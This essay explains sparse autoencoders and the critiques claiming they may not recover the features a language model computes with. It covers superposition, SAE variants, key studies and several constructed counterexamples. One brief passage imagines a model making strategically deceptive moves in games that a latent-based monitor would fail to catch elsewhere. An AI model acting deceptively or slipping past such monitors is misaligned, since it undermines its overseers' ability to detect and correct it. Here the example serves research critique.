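# Whether sparse autoencoders can be redesigned to recover the features a network computes with

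## What a sparse autoencoder does, and two meanings of "feature"

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal numbers of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each list of those numbers as a sum of a few parts, chosen from a stock of thousands or millions. Researchers hope that each part will match something a person can recognise, such as Arabic script or a bug in a program. SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal workings explain its behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to decades of earlier work on sparse coding and dictionary learning.

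SAEs became popular in 2023 and 2024, and critics soon asked whether the parts they find are the ones the language model computes with. If they are not, a different design might do better. Much of that argument depends on what people mean by "feature", the field's word for these parts.

### The numbers inside a language model

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which uses it to compute a result and adds that result to it. Researchers call the resulting running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into a probability for every possible next token.

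A layer has two components. Attention moves information between positions in the text, so that the vector for "it" can include information about the noun it refers to. The feed-forward layer, or MLP, works on one position at a time. It multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies by a second matrix. The simplest such function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Each hidden unit between the two matrices is a neuron. An activation is the whole vector at one layer for one token, whether it comes from the residual stream or from a layer's neurons.

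Neurons are the obvious place to start interpreting a network. The non-linear function acts on each neuron separately, so a single neuron has a distinct role in the computation that a single coordinate of the residual stream lacks. Barez and colleagues recount encouraging early work in which researchers inspected older language networks by hand and found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) connects these efforts to the "neuron doctrine" in neuroscience, the view that the individual neuron is the basic unit of the nervous system.

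Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a neuron in an image model that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. In a small language model that Bricken and colleagues trained, a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Sharkey and colleagues say that attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention component, are no easier to interpret.

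### Superposition

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) offered the explanation that shaped the next few years of research. It hypothesized that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap. A space of 1,000 dimensions holds only 1,000 directions that are exactly perpendicular to one another, but far more that are nearly perpendicular.

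Features with overlapping directions interfere with each other. When one is present, a reading along the other's direction picks up a faint false signal. If features are sparse, meaning each is absent from most inputs, overlapping features seldom occur together, and a function like ReLU can remove the small false signals.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through an example small enough to check by hand. Two features share a single number. One adds 1 to it when present, and the other subtracts 1. A positive number then means the first feature is present, and a negative number means the second is. This fails only when both are present and cancel out. If each feature is independently present in 1% of inputs, a readout with a ReLU recovers about 99% of the variance in each. A purely linear readout recovers at most 50%, however rare the features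 are.

Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce such arrangements. They trained small networks to compress a list of made-up features through a narrower layer and then rebuild the list. With five features and two dimensions, a network whose features were usually present kept the two most important and dropped the other three. As they made the features sparser, the network began to store the others too, in overlapping directions. They said it was very unclear what to generalise to real networks. Some researchers now dispute that superposition is why the neurons of language models look so messy.

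If the hypothesis is right, a neuron is hard to interpret because many feature directions each have some component along it. The natural remedy is to look for the directions themselves instead of interpreting individual neurons. There should be more directions than dimensions, with only a few in use at any moment.

### How the autoencoder works

An SAE searches for such directions. It has an encoder, which reads an activation, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild the activation from what the encoder read. The units in between are its latents. For an activation x, the encoder computes a strength for each latent i:

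fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a learned list of weights, the dot stands for multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results, and bᵢ is a learned offset. The decoder then adds up the directions dᵢ that the latents write, each scaled by its strength, together with a constant vector c:

x̂ = c + f₁(x) d₁ + f₂(x) d₂ + … + fₙ(x) dₙ

The full set of directions is the SAE's dictionary. It is usually much larger than the number of dimensions in x. Training adjusts the weights, offsets and directions to make the following quantity small, on average, over a great many activations:

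loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The other is a sparsity penalty, called an L1 penalty, which grows in proportion to each latent's strength, and λ sets its weight. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) used this version. The factor ‖dᵢ‖, the length of the direction, prevents the SAE from shrinking the penalty by using tiny strengths and very long directions. Researchers measure sparsity by L0, the average number of latents active on an input.

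The loss has no term for what the language model does next with the activation or for whether a person can make sense of a latent.

A small example shows the trade-off. The activation has two numbers, and the dictionary has three directions spaced 120 degrees apart: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). The encoder's weights equal the directions, all offsets are zero, and λ is 1.

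Suppose first that only feature 1 is present, with strength 2, so that x = (2, 0). The encoder's three readings are 2, −1 and −1. ReLU sets the negative ones to 0, and the decoder returns 2 × d₁ = (2, 0), so the SAE reconstructs x exactly even though three features share two dimensions. The loss is 0 for error plus 2 for strength, a total of 2. But a slightly wrong reconstruction can have a lower loss. If training lowers the offset of latent 1 to −0.5, that latent's strength drops to 1.5, the error rises to 0.25, and the total loss falls to 1.75. This underestimation of strength, called shrinkage, is a well-known defect of the L1 penalty.

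Now suppose that feature 1 is present with strength 2 and feature 2 with strength 1, so that x = (1.5, 0.87). With the offsets back at zero, the readings are 1.5, 0 and −1.5. The SAE reports feature 1 alone, at strength 1.5, and misses feature 2 altogether. Its loss is 0.75 for error plus 1.5 for strength, or 2.25. The true strengths would rebuild x perfectly but cost 3, so at this price the loss favours the wrong answer. At λ = 0.1 the order flips, with 0.90 for the wrong answer and 0.30 for the right one. The researcher picks λ, and nothing in the language model says what it should be. (If all three features are present at equal strength, they cancel to (0, 0), and no method could tell that activation from one with no features in it.)

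Later designs mostly change how the SAE enforces sparsity. The original ReLU SAE uses the L1 penalty above. TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k strongest latents on each token. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) scaled them up at OpenAI in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. BatchTopK (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024, *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*) applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens use a single latent and others more than 80. JumpReLU (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024, *Jumping Ahead*) gives each latent its own learned threshold, sets anything below it to zero, and trains on L0 directly.

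All three newer designs rebuild activations more accurately than the ReLU version for the same number of active latents, but a lower loss doesn't necessarily mean that an SAE is better at finding features. In an extreme case described by Gao and colleagues, an SAE with unlimited latents and k = 1 could rebuild every activation perfectly by giving each possible activation its own latent, without explaining any of them.

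### The studies of 2023 and 2024

Two studies from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did the most to establish the method. The models they examined are small or old by current standards, but the studies shaped the later debate.

Bricken and colleagues began with about the simplest language model that has a feed-forward layer, a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. They trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from those neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents, and looked most closely at one with 4,096. One of its latents responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activated the latent and 98% of those that activated it strongly. No neuron behaved like it; the closest one responded to a mixture of non-English languages. The researchers also ablated the latent, meaning they switched it off and measured the change in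 the model's output, and found that the model got worse at predicting Arabic text.

To see whether such latents were typical, one author scored 162 latents and neurons for interpretability without knowing which were which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the scorer could not even guess what it represented. The median latent scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The team then automated the test by having Claude write a description of each latent and use only that description to predict how active the latent would be on new text. A latent's automated interpretability score measures how well these predictions match its actual activity. Latents again scored significantly higher than neurons.

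The team also replaced the neurons' activations with the SAE's reconstruction to measure how much of the layer's function the dictionary captured. The model kept 79% of the benefit that the feed-forward layer brings to its predictions, and 94.5% with the largest dictionary.

Larger dictionaries also divided concepts more finely. In a dictionary of 512 latents, one latent responded to base64, a way of writing binary data as text. In a dictionary of 4,096, three did. One responded more to letters, another responded more to digits, and the third responded to base64 that encodes ordinary text. Bricken and colleagues called this feature splitting.

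They also considered whether a latent might describe only the text, since an activation reflects both the text and what the model does to it. Critics would later press this question. To check, they shuffled the entries of the model's weight matrices and trained an SAE on the scrambled model. Many of the resulting latents responded to one particular token, and the researchers could not make much sense of the rest. This is decent evidence that the original latents reflected something the model had learned, but weaker evidence that each latent is a unit of the model's own calculation. The researchers said they were agnostic about whether models are fundamentally composed of features.

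Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. They trained three SAEs on the residual stream at the model's middle layer, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

Some of these latents were abstract. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, although the SAE was trained only on text. When the researchers held it at ten times its highest normal strength, the model described itself as the bridge. Another latent responded to errors in computer code. Raising it on a correct program made the model output a false error message, and lowering it far enough on a faulty program made the model predict the output the program would have given without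 the bug.

The dictionaries were incomplete. Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London, but the team found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest SAE. In that SAE, 65% of the latents were dead, meaning they never activated across a sample of 10 million tokens. Whether a concept had a latent depended closely on how often the concept appeared in text. The team estimated that a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working latents.

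Scores like the 79% above compare the SAE's reconstruction with deleting the activation altogether. Gao and colleagues caution that deleting the residual stream does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well. Their own SAE for OpenAI's GPT-4, with 16 million latents, scored 98.2% on that scale. But when its reconstruction replaced the original activation, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

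### Features of the activations and features of the model

Bricken and colleagues called their SAE latents "features", a word Elhage and colleagues had already used for the properties that a network stores in superposition. The shared word makes it easy to assume that an SAE has recovered those properties. Critics have since separated the two meanings and proposed a working test for each.

Features of the activations are directions that compactly describe the statistics of the activations. Of all the ways to break up the activations at a given layer, the best is the one that lets you write them down in the fewest bits. Looking for these features requires only a large sample of activations.

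Features of the model, or computational features, are the variables that the model's later computations use. The whole model can be drawn as a causal graph, with a node for each feature and an arrow wherever an earlier feature helps to compute a later one. The computational features are the ones that make this graph as simple as possible, with few arrows and with separate clusters for separate jobs. A sample of activations from one layer is not enough to identify them, because the arrows depend on what the model's later weights do with those activations.

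The two meanings sometimes pick out the same features. The forum essay *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features…*, which compares a model's own features with those an SAE finds, points out that the only task of the networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* was to compress a list of features. An SAE has much the same task, so it is unsurprising that it finds the same features, but a language model has to do more than compress features.

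The essay's thought experiment involves a language model that never saw Wikipedia in training, and an SAE trained on that model's activations while it reads text that includes Wikipedia. The SAE may well find a latent for the style of Wikipedia's citations, because such a latent helps to compress the activations. But training would not have led the model to dedicate a direction to that style, so the latent would be a feature of the activations but not of the model. The essay's author is worried about this, "though not confident". The two kinds of feature can also differ on ordinary data, since activations can carry structure that the model never uses.

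The difference would matter for monitoring a model. In another of the essay's examples, a model playing strategy games makes deceptive moves using a broad variable for power dynamics. It has no separate variable for strategic deception, but its deceptive moves happen to cluster in one direction in these games, so an SAE trained on it finds a latent that seems to stand for strategic deception. A monitor built on that latent would miss deception that arose from the same variable in other settings.

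Steering experiments like those on Claude 3 Sonnet are relevant here because they show that later layers respond to a latent's direction. But they do not show that the direction is one of the model's own variables, since steering along a blend of two variables would also change the output, often in a way that makes sense.

Being interpretable to humans is a third property, which neither test guarantees. Still, the early studies mostly aimed for it, and Templeton and colleagues describe the SAE's training loss as only a proxy for it. Bricken and colleagues had first looked for a measure close to the fewest-bits test, hoping that the best dictionary would minimise total information. They abandoned this guide because total information did not generally track how interpretable the latents seemed.

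Computational features can be just as hard to interpret. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. Instead of adding and carrying as a person would, the network used a Fourier transform, which turns numbers into combinations of waves, and researchers understood its method only in retrospect. A good description of a latent also doesn't show that the latent matters to the model, because, as Shi and colleagues note, a network need not use a feature that people can describe well. They grade claims about features on six levels, from mere presence in an activation to a faithful account of the mechanism.

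## Why reconstructing activations can miss the features a network uses

Two language models could produce identical activations at some layer but then use them differently. An SAE's training would favour the same dictionary for both, and that dictionary could match the features used by at most one of them.

In January 2025, critics turned this observation into a general argument against breaking up one layer's activations in isolation. The argument applies to SAEs and to older methods such as principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. The critics support it with four invented cases, each simple enough that the right answer is clear from the start.

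### Structure in the data that the model ignores

Suppose a model takes in two numbers, x and y. In the data, every pair lies on one complicated curve, but the model treats the two numbers as unrelated. For instance, x could be the date and y the time of sunrise in a particular town. The date determines the time of sunrise, so the pairs trace out a curve. A model that computes 2x + 3y doesn't use this relationship, and would apply the same formula to a date in June paired with a sunrise at noon.

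Anyone who studied this model's activations would see the curve and might think the model had learned it. Real text is full of such relationships, and no model of finite size can learn to use them all. Since activations are transformations of the input, many of the unused relationships still appear in them. The critics conclude that fully explaining a model's activations may be harder than fully explaining the model. They add that SAEs trained on different datasets find quite different latents in the same model, although the model's own variables presumably don't depend on the researcher's choice of dataset.

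*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) similarly distinguishes between information that someone could decode from an activation and information that later computations use. It cites work in which models encoded linguistic properties their training task did not require. It also cites evidence that the accuracy of a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property off the activations, need not reflect how much the property matters to the model's behaviour. The usual check is to remove or change the information and see whether later computations change as expected. This check would work in the sunrise example, where a researcher could push the activation off the curve and find that the model keeps using the same formula.

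### A curve cut into the wrong pieces

Suppose the model does use a curve that winds through ten dimensions of the activation space. An SAE with 500 latents covers the curve with 500 directions, one for each small segment. The model's later layers read the same curve through 100 directions, which are spaced more widely than the SAE's along most of the curve but much more closely along a few stretches that matter for the model's task. Some latents may come close to one of the 100 directions, but most will not.

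The SAE's training would not close this gap. Suppose the curve is a circle of radius 1, the data cover it evenly, and one latent is active at a time. The reconstruction is off by at most about 0.006 with 500 evenly spaced directions, but can be off by 0.03 with 100. The loss is therefore lower with 500 directions. It is also lower when the directions are evenly spaced, whereas the model's 100 directions are closer together where precision is useful.

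*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) derives that an SAE's loss is a sum of separate terms, one for each feature, if each latent serves a single feature and different features occupy perpendicular parts of the space. ("Manifolds" are curves, surfaces and their higher-dimensional relatives.) How finely the SAE divides a curve among latents then depends on how much an extra latent would lower the loss there compared with other features, and not on how later layers use the curve.

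Part of this case has been observed in a real model. GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, represents each token's position in the text, and SAEs trained on its activations from before the first layer split that information into segments in this way. We are assuming that later layers read the curve through different directions.

### Colour and shape

In the next case, a model represents four kinds of object: blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles. Its later layers use colour and shape separately, so its features are blue, red, square and circle. An SAE with four latents could learn those features, but it could also learn one latent for each kind of object, which would give a lower sparsity penalty.

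Let u be the direction for blue and v the direction for square, both of length 1 and perpendicular to each other. The activation for a blue square is x = u + v, and an SAE can rebuild it in two ways:

- Separate latents: x = 1 · u + 1 · v. Two latents are active, and their strengths add up to 2.
- A merged latent: x = √2 · (u + v)/√2. One latent is active, at strength √2, or about 1.41. (Dividing by √2 gives the merged direction a length of 1.)

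The separate latents and the merged latent both reconstruct the activations exactly, so their losses differ only in the L1 penalty, which is 2λ for the separate latents and 1.41λ for the merged one. The merged latent has the lower loss at every positive λ, so adjusting the penalty's weight doesn't recover the separate latents.

Dropping the L1 penalty doesn't necessarily help either. In a TopK SAE with k = 1, the merged latent reconstructs a blue square perfectly, while a separate latent for blue leaves out the square and has a squared error of 1. With k = 2, the merged latent and the separate latents both reconstruct it perfectly, so the loss doesn't distinguish between them. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) finds that SAEs with the wrong L0 learn latents that mix features, and that most SAEs in use have an L0 that is too low.

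In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) tested the colour-and-shape case on tiny neural networks. Each network compressed four features, two from each of two sets, into two dimensions. Across a hundredfold range of learning rates and penalty weights, SAEs trained on the compressed activations mostly learned pairs of features. Some still learned pairs when three quarters of the inputs contained only one feature.

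Some readers objected that the experiment was unfair to the SAEs. The networks had stored the two features of each set as opposite directions, and nothing in the activations distinguished the original features. In one version of the data, every activation lay exactly on a diagonal between two features, so pairs of features described the data more naturally than single features did. One reader counted the result as a success for the SAE. That defence seems right, but it also supports the critics, because the networks' outputs depended on the four original features and the activations did not reveal them.

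### Why a larger dictionary merges more

Two colours and two shapes give four features and four combinations, so merging takes no extra latents, but it usually takes many more. Suppose objects have three attributes, colour, shape and size, with ten possible values each. Each value has its own direction of length 1, perpendicular to all the others.

| Dictionary | Latents needed | L0 | Sum of strengths |
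|---|---|---|---|
| All three attributes separate | 30 | 3 | 3 |
| Two attributes merged, one separate | 110 | 2 | 2.41 |
| All three merged | 1,000 | 1 | 1.73 |

An SAE with only 30 latents does best by giving each attribute its own latent, since 30 latents for combinations would cover just 3% of the possible objects. An SAE with 1,000 latents can give every combination its own latent, and the penalty favours doing so. The shift from separate to merged attributes can also happen one latent at a time. Once all 30 attributes have latents, a 31st is useful only if it represents a combination. A latent for large blue squares, for example, cuts the sum of strengths from 3 to 1.73 whenever a large blue square appears. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives a smaller example with three colours and three shapes, in which a small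 SAE learns six latents, one per attribute, and a larger SAE learns nine, one per combination.

In a real language model, extra latents could also learn rarer features, since there are always more of them to learn. Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, argues that SAEs will often use these latents for common combinations of features instead. As a rough calculation, take λ = 0.1 and features of strength 1. Learning a missing feature removes an error of 1 and adds a penalty of 0.1, so it saves about 0.9 each time the feature appears. Merging two features the SAE already has saves 0.1 × (2 − 1.41), or about 0.06, each time the pair appears. The merged latent therefore reduces the loss more if the pair is more than about 15 times as common as the missing feature. Some concepts in text are thousands of times as common as others, so this condition is easy to meet.

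The SAE's encoder can switch between separate and merged latents. If the latent for blue has weights u − v, its activation is 1 when blue occurs alone and 0 when blue and square occur together, so the merged latent represents the pair.

Till uses this to reinterpret feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues had found a latent for "the" in mathematical prose. In a larger dictionary, they found one latent for "the" in complex analysis and another for "the" in topology and abstract algebra. They suggested that larger dictionaries might be converging on a finer set of true features. Till proposes instead that the model has separate features for "the", for mathematics and for each branch of it, and that larger SAEs have room for more combinations of these features.

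Merging features doesn't always lower L0, as the critics point out. For example, if there are two sets of nine features and an average input contains three from each set, separate latents give a dictionary of 18 latents with an L0 of 6. A dictionary with one latent for every pair of features, one from each set, has 81 latents and an L0 of 9 if each latent activates whenever both of its features are present. A well-tuned SAE would therefore learn the separate features. But the model might be using the 81 pairs, in which case the SAE would make the opposite mistake of separating features that the model uses in combination.

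A model could have good reason to use single units for pairs of properties, such as a colour and a shape. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, considers a network with one unit for each coloured shape. A later neuron can then respond to black circles and white triangles but not to black triangles or white circles. If the network has separate units for colours and shapes, no single neuron that adds up its inputs and applies a threshold can do this. Black, white, circle and triangle each appear once in the first two objects and once in the other two, so the neuron's inputs for the first two add up to the same total as its inputs for the other two. The first two therefore can't both be above the threshold while the other two are both below it. Olah also notes that a probe could easily detect "red" in the network with one unit per coloured shape, even though it seems wrong to say this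 network has a feature for red.

### Ten neurons that compute a square

The remaining case is the by-products of computation. Suppose a feed-forward layer receives a number x and has to output x². Each of its ten neurons multiplies x by a weight, adds an offset and applies a ReLU, and the layer outputs a weighted sum of the ten results.

For x between 0 and 10, the neurons could compute ReLU(x), ReLU(x − 1) and so on up to ReLU(x − 9), with an output weight of 1 for the first and 2 for each of the others. When x is 3, the neurons hold the values 3, 2, 1 and seven zeros, and the output is 3 + 4 + 2 = 9. When x is 2.5, the output is 6.5, close to the true square of 6.25.

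The rest of the model uses only one direction in the ten neurons' ten-dimensional space, the one given by the output weights. Changing the values 3, 2, 1 to 5, 1, 1 doesn't affect anything downstream, because the weighted sums 3 + 4 + 2 and 5 + 2 + 2 are both 9. An SAE trained on these activations has no information about the output weights. It would find several directions that reconstruct the activations well, but probably not the direction for x².

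A reader who tried this example got similar results with principal component analysis. Without offsets, the activations for positive x are all multiples of one vector and those for negative x are all multiples of another, so the analysis finds the space those two vectors span. The reader also found that gradients solve the problem in this small case. The gradient measures how the output changes with a slight change in each neuron. It always points along the direction of the output weights, but it gets that direction from the weights themselves and not from the activations.

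With a single output, a researcher could also just look at the output weights. The critics' more realistic version has a layer of 40,000 neurons that computes 80,000 such functions, each using ten neurons, and writes the results to a residual stream of 10,000 dimensions. The average neuron is therefore used in 20 functions. Each function has its own ten-dimensional subspace, these subspaces overlap, and later layers may read only one direction in each. The other directions would still be active on inputs related to their function, so many would look interpretable to someone reading examples of text. Any function that needs several neurons leaves such by-products, whether or not it involves arithmetic. Shi and colleagues review a related proof that, for certain families of yes-or-no tasks, a network that can compute every task needs more width than a layer that only stores the answers.

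Bushnaq goes further in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, saying that the features a model uses need not form a dictionary for its activations at all. In the squaring layer, for example, the one useful feature is x², and no multiple of that single direction will rebuild the ten neurons' values. A method that must reconstruct the whole activation therefore has to include directions the model never uses.

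### What the cases prove

The colour-and-shape case proves that activations alone do not determine a model's features. Suppose two models share the activations described above, in which a blue square is u + v. In the first model, the next layer has one neuron that reads u, another that reads v, and one each for red and circle. In the second, the next layer has a neuron that computes ReLU(u · x + v · x − 1), which is 1 for a blue square and 0 for the other three objects. Three more neurons do the same for the other objects. The first model then computes with colours and shapes and the second with whole objects, but no analysis of the activations they share could reveal this difference.

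This may seem to conflict with a theorem that Peng, Kleinberg and Garg prove in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026). They assume that every activation is an exact sum of at most K directions from a suitable set, and that the inputs include a rich enough range of every combination of K features. Under these assumptions, no other exact dictionary can manage with fewer than K active latents, and any smaller exact dictionary must sometimes use at least 2K. Their informal example is a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". The word saves effort until the person needs to describe a tree alone, which takes something like "sidewalktree, no sidewalk".

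The theorem limits the problem by showing that merging features stops helping when they occur in all combinations. But coloured shapes don't meet this condition, because a square always has exactly one colour. Peng and colleagues note that if two features always occur together in the data, nothing can disentangle them. The theorem also concerns the best description of the activations, so the same dictionary would be best for two models that used those activations differently.

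These four constructed cases show that a mismatch is possible, but not how often it happens in real language models or what share of a dictionary it affects. Researchers have measured some related failures in real SAEs, including feature absorption (*A is for Absorption*, 2024).

### Replies from readers

Other researchers replied to the argument in detail, and one said that the colour-and-shape case did not need information from later layers. If colour and shape have separate directions, the difference between a blue square and a red square is the same vector as the difference between a blue circle and a red circle. A researcher could look for such patterns in the activations and choose separate latents wherever they appear. The critics accepted that the pattern is detectable but said its presence does not show that the model uses it, since both models in the proof above have the pattern.

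The same reader laid out a range of views. The mildest is that sensible assumptions about activations will find most of the model's features, and later layers are needed only for awkward exceptions. A middle view is that many decompositions are possible but most are closely related, so finding any of them is progress. The harshest is that any decomposition made without considering later layers will mislead. The reader thought the four cases did not rule out the milder views, and the critics agreed that theirs was "not a knockdown argument".

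Others proposed testing latents after finding them. A researcher can change a latent and check the effect on the output, or train the SAE on random sequences of tokens and see whether it finds equally convincing latents. These tests would catch many latents like the sunrise curve, but they are less useful in the other cases. The critics replied that, as with steering, changing a direction that is only close to one of the model's variables would also affect the output.

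Another reader questioned whether a mismatch matters, because people can usefully describe a system at several levels. Knowing that a model represents "red" and "square" would be valuable even if the model itself works with "red square", or the other way round. The reader added that translating between the two descriptions loses little, since the combined effects of "red square" and "red circle" on later layers should equal the effect of "red".

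The critics answered that this defence would work just as well for the network's raw neurons. The neurons' values describe the activations with no error, and every feature is some combination of them, so the neurons also contain the right information, only broken down differently from how the model uses it. In the critics' view, the whole job of a decomposition is to work out the model's variables from its later computations, so anyone who has to do that afterwards has conceded that the decomposition didn't do its job.

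The reader called this fair but still held that a description in concepts people understand is far more useful than a list of neuron values. I think the two sides want different things.

 

Sparse autoencoder features that differ from the ones a network uses can still be good enough for browsing the model's concepts, but not for tracing how it reaches an answer.

### Three remedies

If the problem is that a decomposition lacks information about the network, the critics see three ways to supply more of it.

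One option is to make better assumptions about how models organise their features. An SAE designed for curves, or for sets of attributes that combine freely, would not have to represent them with single directions or merged latents. But this approach is circular, because researchers need to understand how features relate to one another to choose the right assumptions, and they usually plan to learn that by starting with a good decomposition of the activations.

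Another approach is to use information from more than one layer. A method could decompose several layers together and penalise the number of connections between their features, or it could use gradients, as in the squaring example. Transcoders, which predict a layer's output from its input, are another example. One reader doubted that they would help with all four cases. If a layer only rotates the sunrise curve, a transcoder can still cut the curve into segments and predict each rotated segment from the original. It is also unclear why a transcoder would separate colour from shape if both layers allow either description. The critics agreed that the basic versions of these methods have much the same problems as SAEs, but considered the methods a step in the right direction.

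The last approach is to decompose the weights, either alongside the activations or instead of them. The weights contain everything about how the model computes, so in principle a method could split them directly into simple parts that each do one job, without finding features first. A layer has far more weights than activations, which makes the search harder. Even with full access to a network, there may be more than one valid explanation of how it works. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), researchers trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found many different sets of neurons that reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and several valid interpretations of each set. A method based on weights would therefore still need a rule for choosing among explanations, such as preferring the simplest.

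Working out what the parts mean would also require data. As one reader pointed out, someone who knew every weight of a classifier that separates A from B still couldn't tell whether it is safe without knowing what A and B are.

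## How human expectations enter the results

SAEs train on unlabeled data, and their loss does not reward latents for making sense to people. So when a latent responds to the Golden Gate Bridge or to bugs in code, the match with a human concept looks like independent evidence that the language model uses that concept.

Human ideas can influence an SAE's results even when it is trained without labels. People wrote the text that the model processes, and they decide what kind of structure an SAE is designed to find, how to score the results, and which latents to examine. Each of these can favour familiar concepts, whether or not the model computes with them. Finding familiar concepts is therefore weaker evidence that the model uses them than it looks.

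### Bushes in the data

In a forum discussion, one researcher illustrated this point with an imaginary image network that describes each object by two variables, how tree-like it is and how big it is. A fir is high on both, a house is big but not tree-like, and a bush is small and moderately tree-like. An SAE trained on this network may learn one latent for firs, one for houses and one for bushes, for the same reason that it may learn "blue square" instead of "blue" and "square". With a larger dictionary, it may learn separate latents for checkerberry bushes and honeyberry bushes.

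Anyone who finds the "bush" latent will recognise it at once, but they already knew that the pictures contained bushes and had a word for them. The latent shows only that the activations still carry enough information to tell a bush from a fir. It doesn't show that the network has a variable for bushes, and in this example the network has none.

The same researcher imagined a model that draws animals on request. Its early layers turn the request into fifty numbers, such as furriness, size and length of tail, and its later layers draw a picture from those numbers. An SAE trained on the later layers might find latents for giraffes and elephants, and a larger one might find a latent for fat giraffes. But those layers use only the fifty numbers. Someone who set the numbers by hand could make the model draw a unicorn, even if no unicorn appeared in its training data. A researcher could not predict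 this from a list of animals without knowing the fifty variables.

Other researchers in the discussion defended SAEs. One pointed out that training reinforces a language model's ability to detect regularities in text, so many of the clusters in its activations should reflect concepts that the model did learn.

Another said that the animal-drawing model differs from a language model because it does only one task. A language model does many, and it would waste space by keeping a variable for an animal's height in use while processing a Latin sentence. Only a few of its variables should therefore matter at any moment, which is the assumption behind SAEs. A limited dictionary would also push an SAE towards the model's own variables, since fifty latents for animal drawing take up less room than a thousand latents for individual animals.

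But a large dictionary removes this pressure, as it does with coloured shapes. If a model had 1,000 jobs like animal drawing, a million latents would cover every individual case, and the largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million latents.

### Assumptions in the design

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) uses SAEs to illustrate how theory shapes results that seem free of it. Unsupervised methods generally cannot separate data into its underlying factors without assuming something about those factors. The design of an SAE rests on the assumptions that features are directions and that few of them are active at once. TopK and JumpReLU SAEs set weak activations to zero, which adds the assumption that a feature is rarely both weakly active and important. Researchers may adopt such assumptions because they expect them to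 fit the data or to make the results easier to understand.

The two reasons can conflict. The researcher who proposed the bush example argued that good summary variables are often not sparse. A gas always has a temperature and a volume, and the two can occur in almost any combination. Formality might be a similar variable in text, since every sentence has some degree of it. A formality latent would be penalised on nearly every token in an SAE with an L1 penalty, and would take up one of the k places on nearly every token in a TopK SAE. Both designs therefore favour latents that are active less often, such as one for legal contracts. People will probably find the contracts latent easier to recognise, and a short list of active latents easier to read, but that doesn't mean the model uses the contracts latent as a variable.

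### Scores that reward a description

A latent that nobody can describe gets a low automated interpretability score. The low score is justified if the latent responds to a jumble of unrelated things, but the latent may instead track a real variable of the model that people have no ready words for. The score doesn't distinguish these cases, so a researcher who picks the SAE design with the best score selects against both kinds of latent.

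Another critique concerns what researchers expect features to be like. It separates a weak claim, that models represent some of their variables as directions, from a strong one, that a model's whole computation consists of such variables. The evidence for the weak claim is good. Much SAE research also assumes that each variable has a single meaning that people can work out from the text that activates it. Together with the strong claim, this assumption implies that a long enough list of labelled latents would fully describe a model, a picture the critique calls the strong feature hypothesis.

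It offers several reasons for doubt. A program that repeats a step may keep a counter of the repetitions. If a language model had a direction for such a counter, the direction could be essential to its answers, yet no pattern in the text would reveal its purpose. A system's behaviour can also depend on information that no variable represents. The chess program AlphaZero may choose one move over another because its search through possible continuations favoured that move, and no single part of the program need represent the reason. Finally, a label can leave the computation unexplained. A latent labelled "Arabic" might depend only on the alphabet or also on grammar, and these would be very different computations.

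None of this rules out using SAEs to find examples of worrying concepts inside a model, but it is a much bigger problem for the plan to list all of a model's features and check that each one is safe.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider the possibility that some of a model's concepts, which they call "alien concepts", are impossible for people to understand. People could learn other unfamiliar concepts with effort, as researchers did with the Fourier method in the network that learned modular addition. If a model's behaviour depended heavily on alien concepts, interpretability research might be unable to explain it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the contrary hope the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its weak form holds that people can understand most of what matters to the behaviour of such a system, and its strong form holds that they can understand all of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi present both forms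 as conjectures and offer no argument for either.

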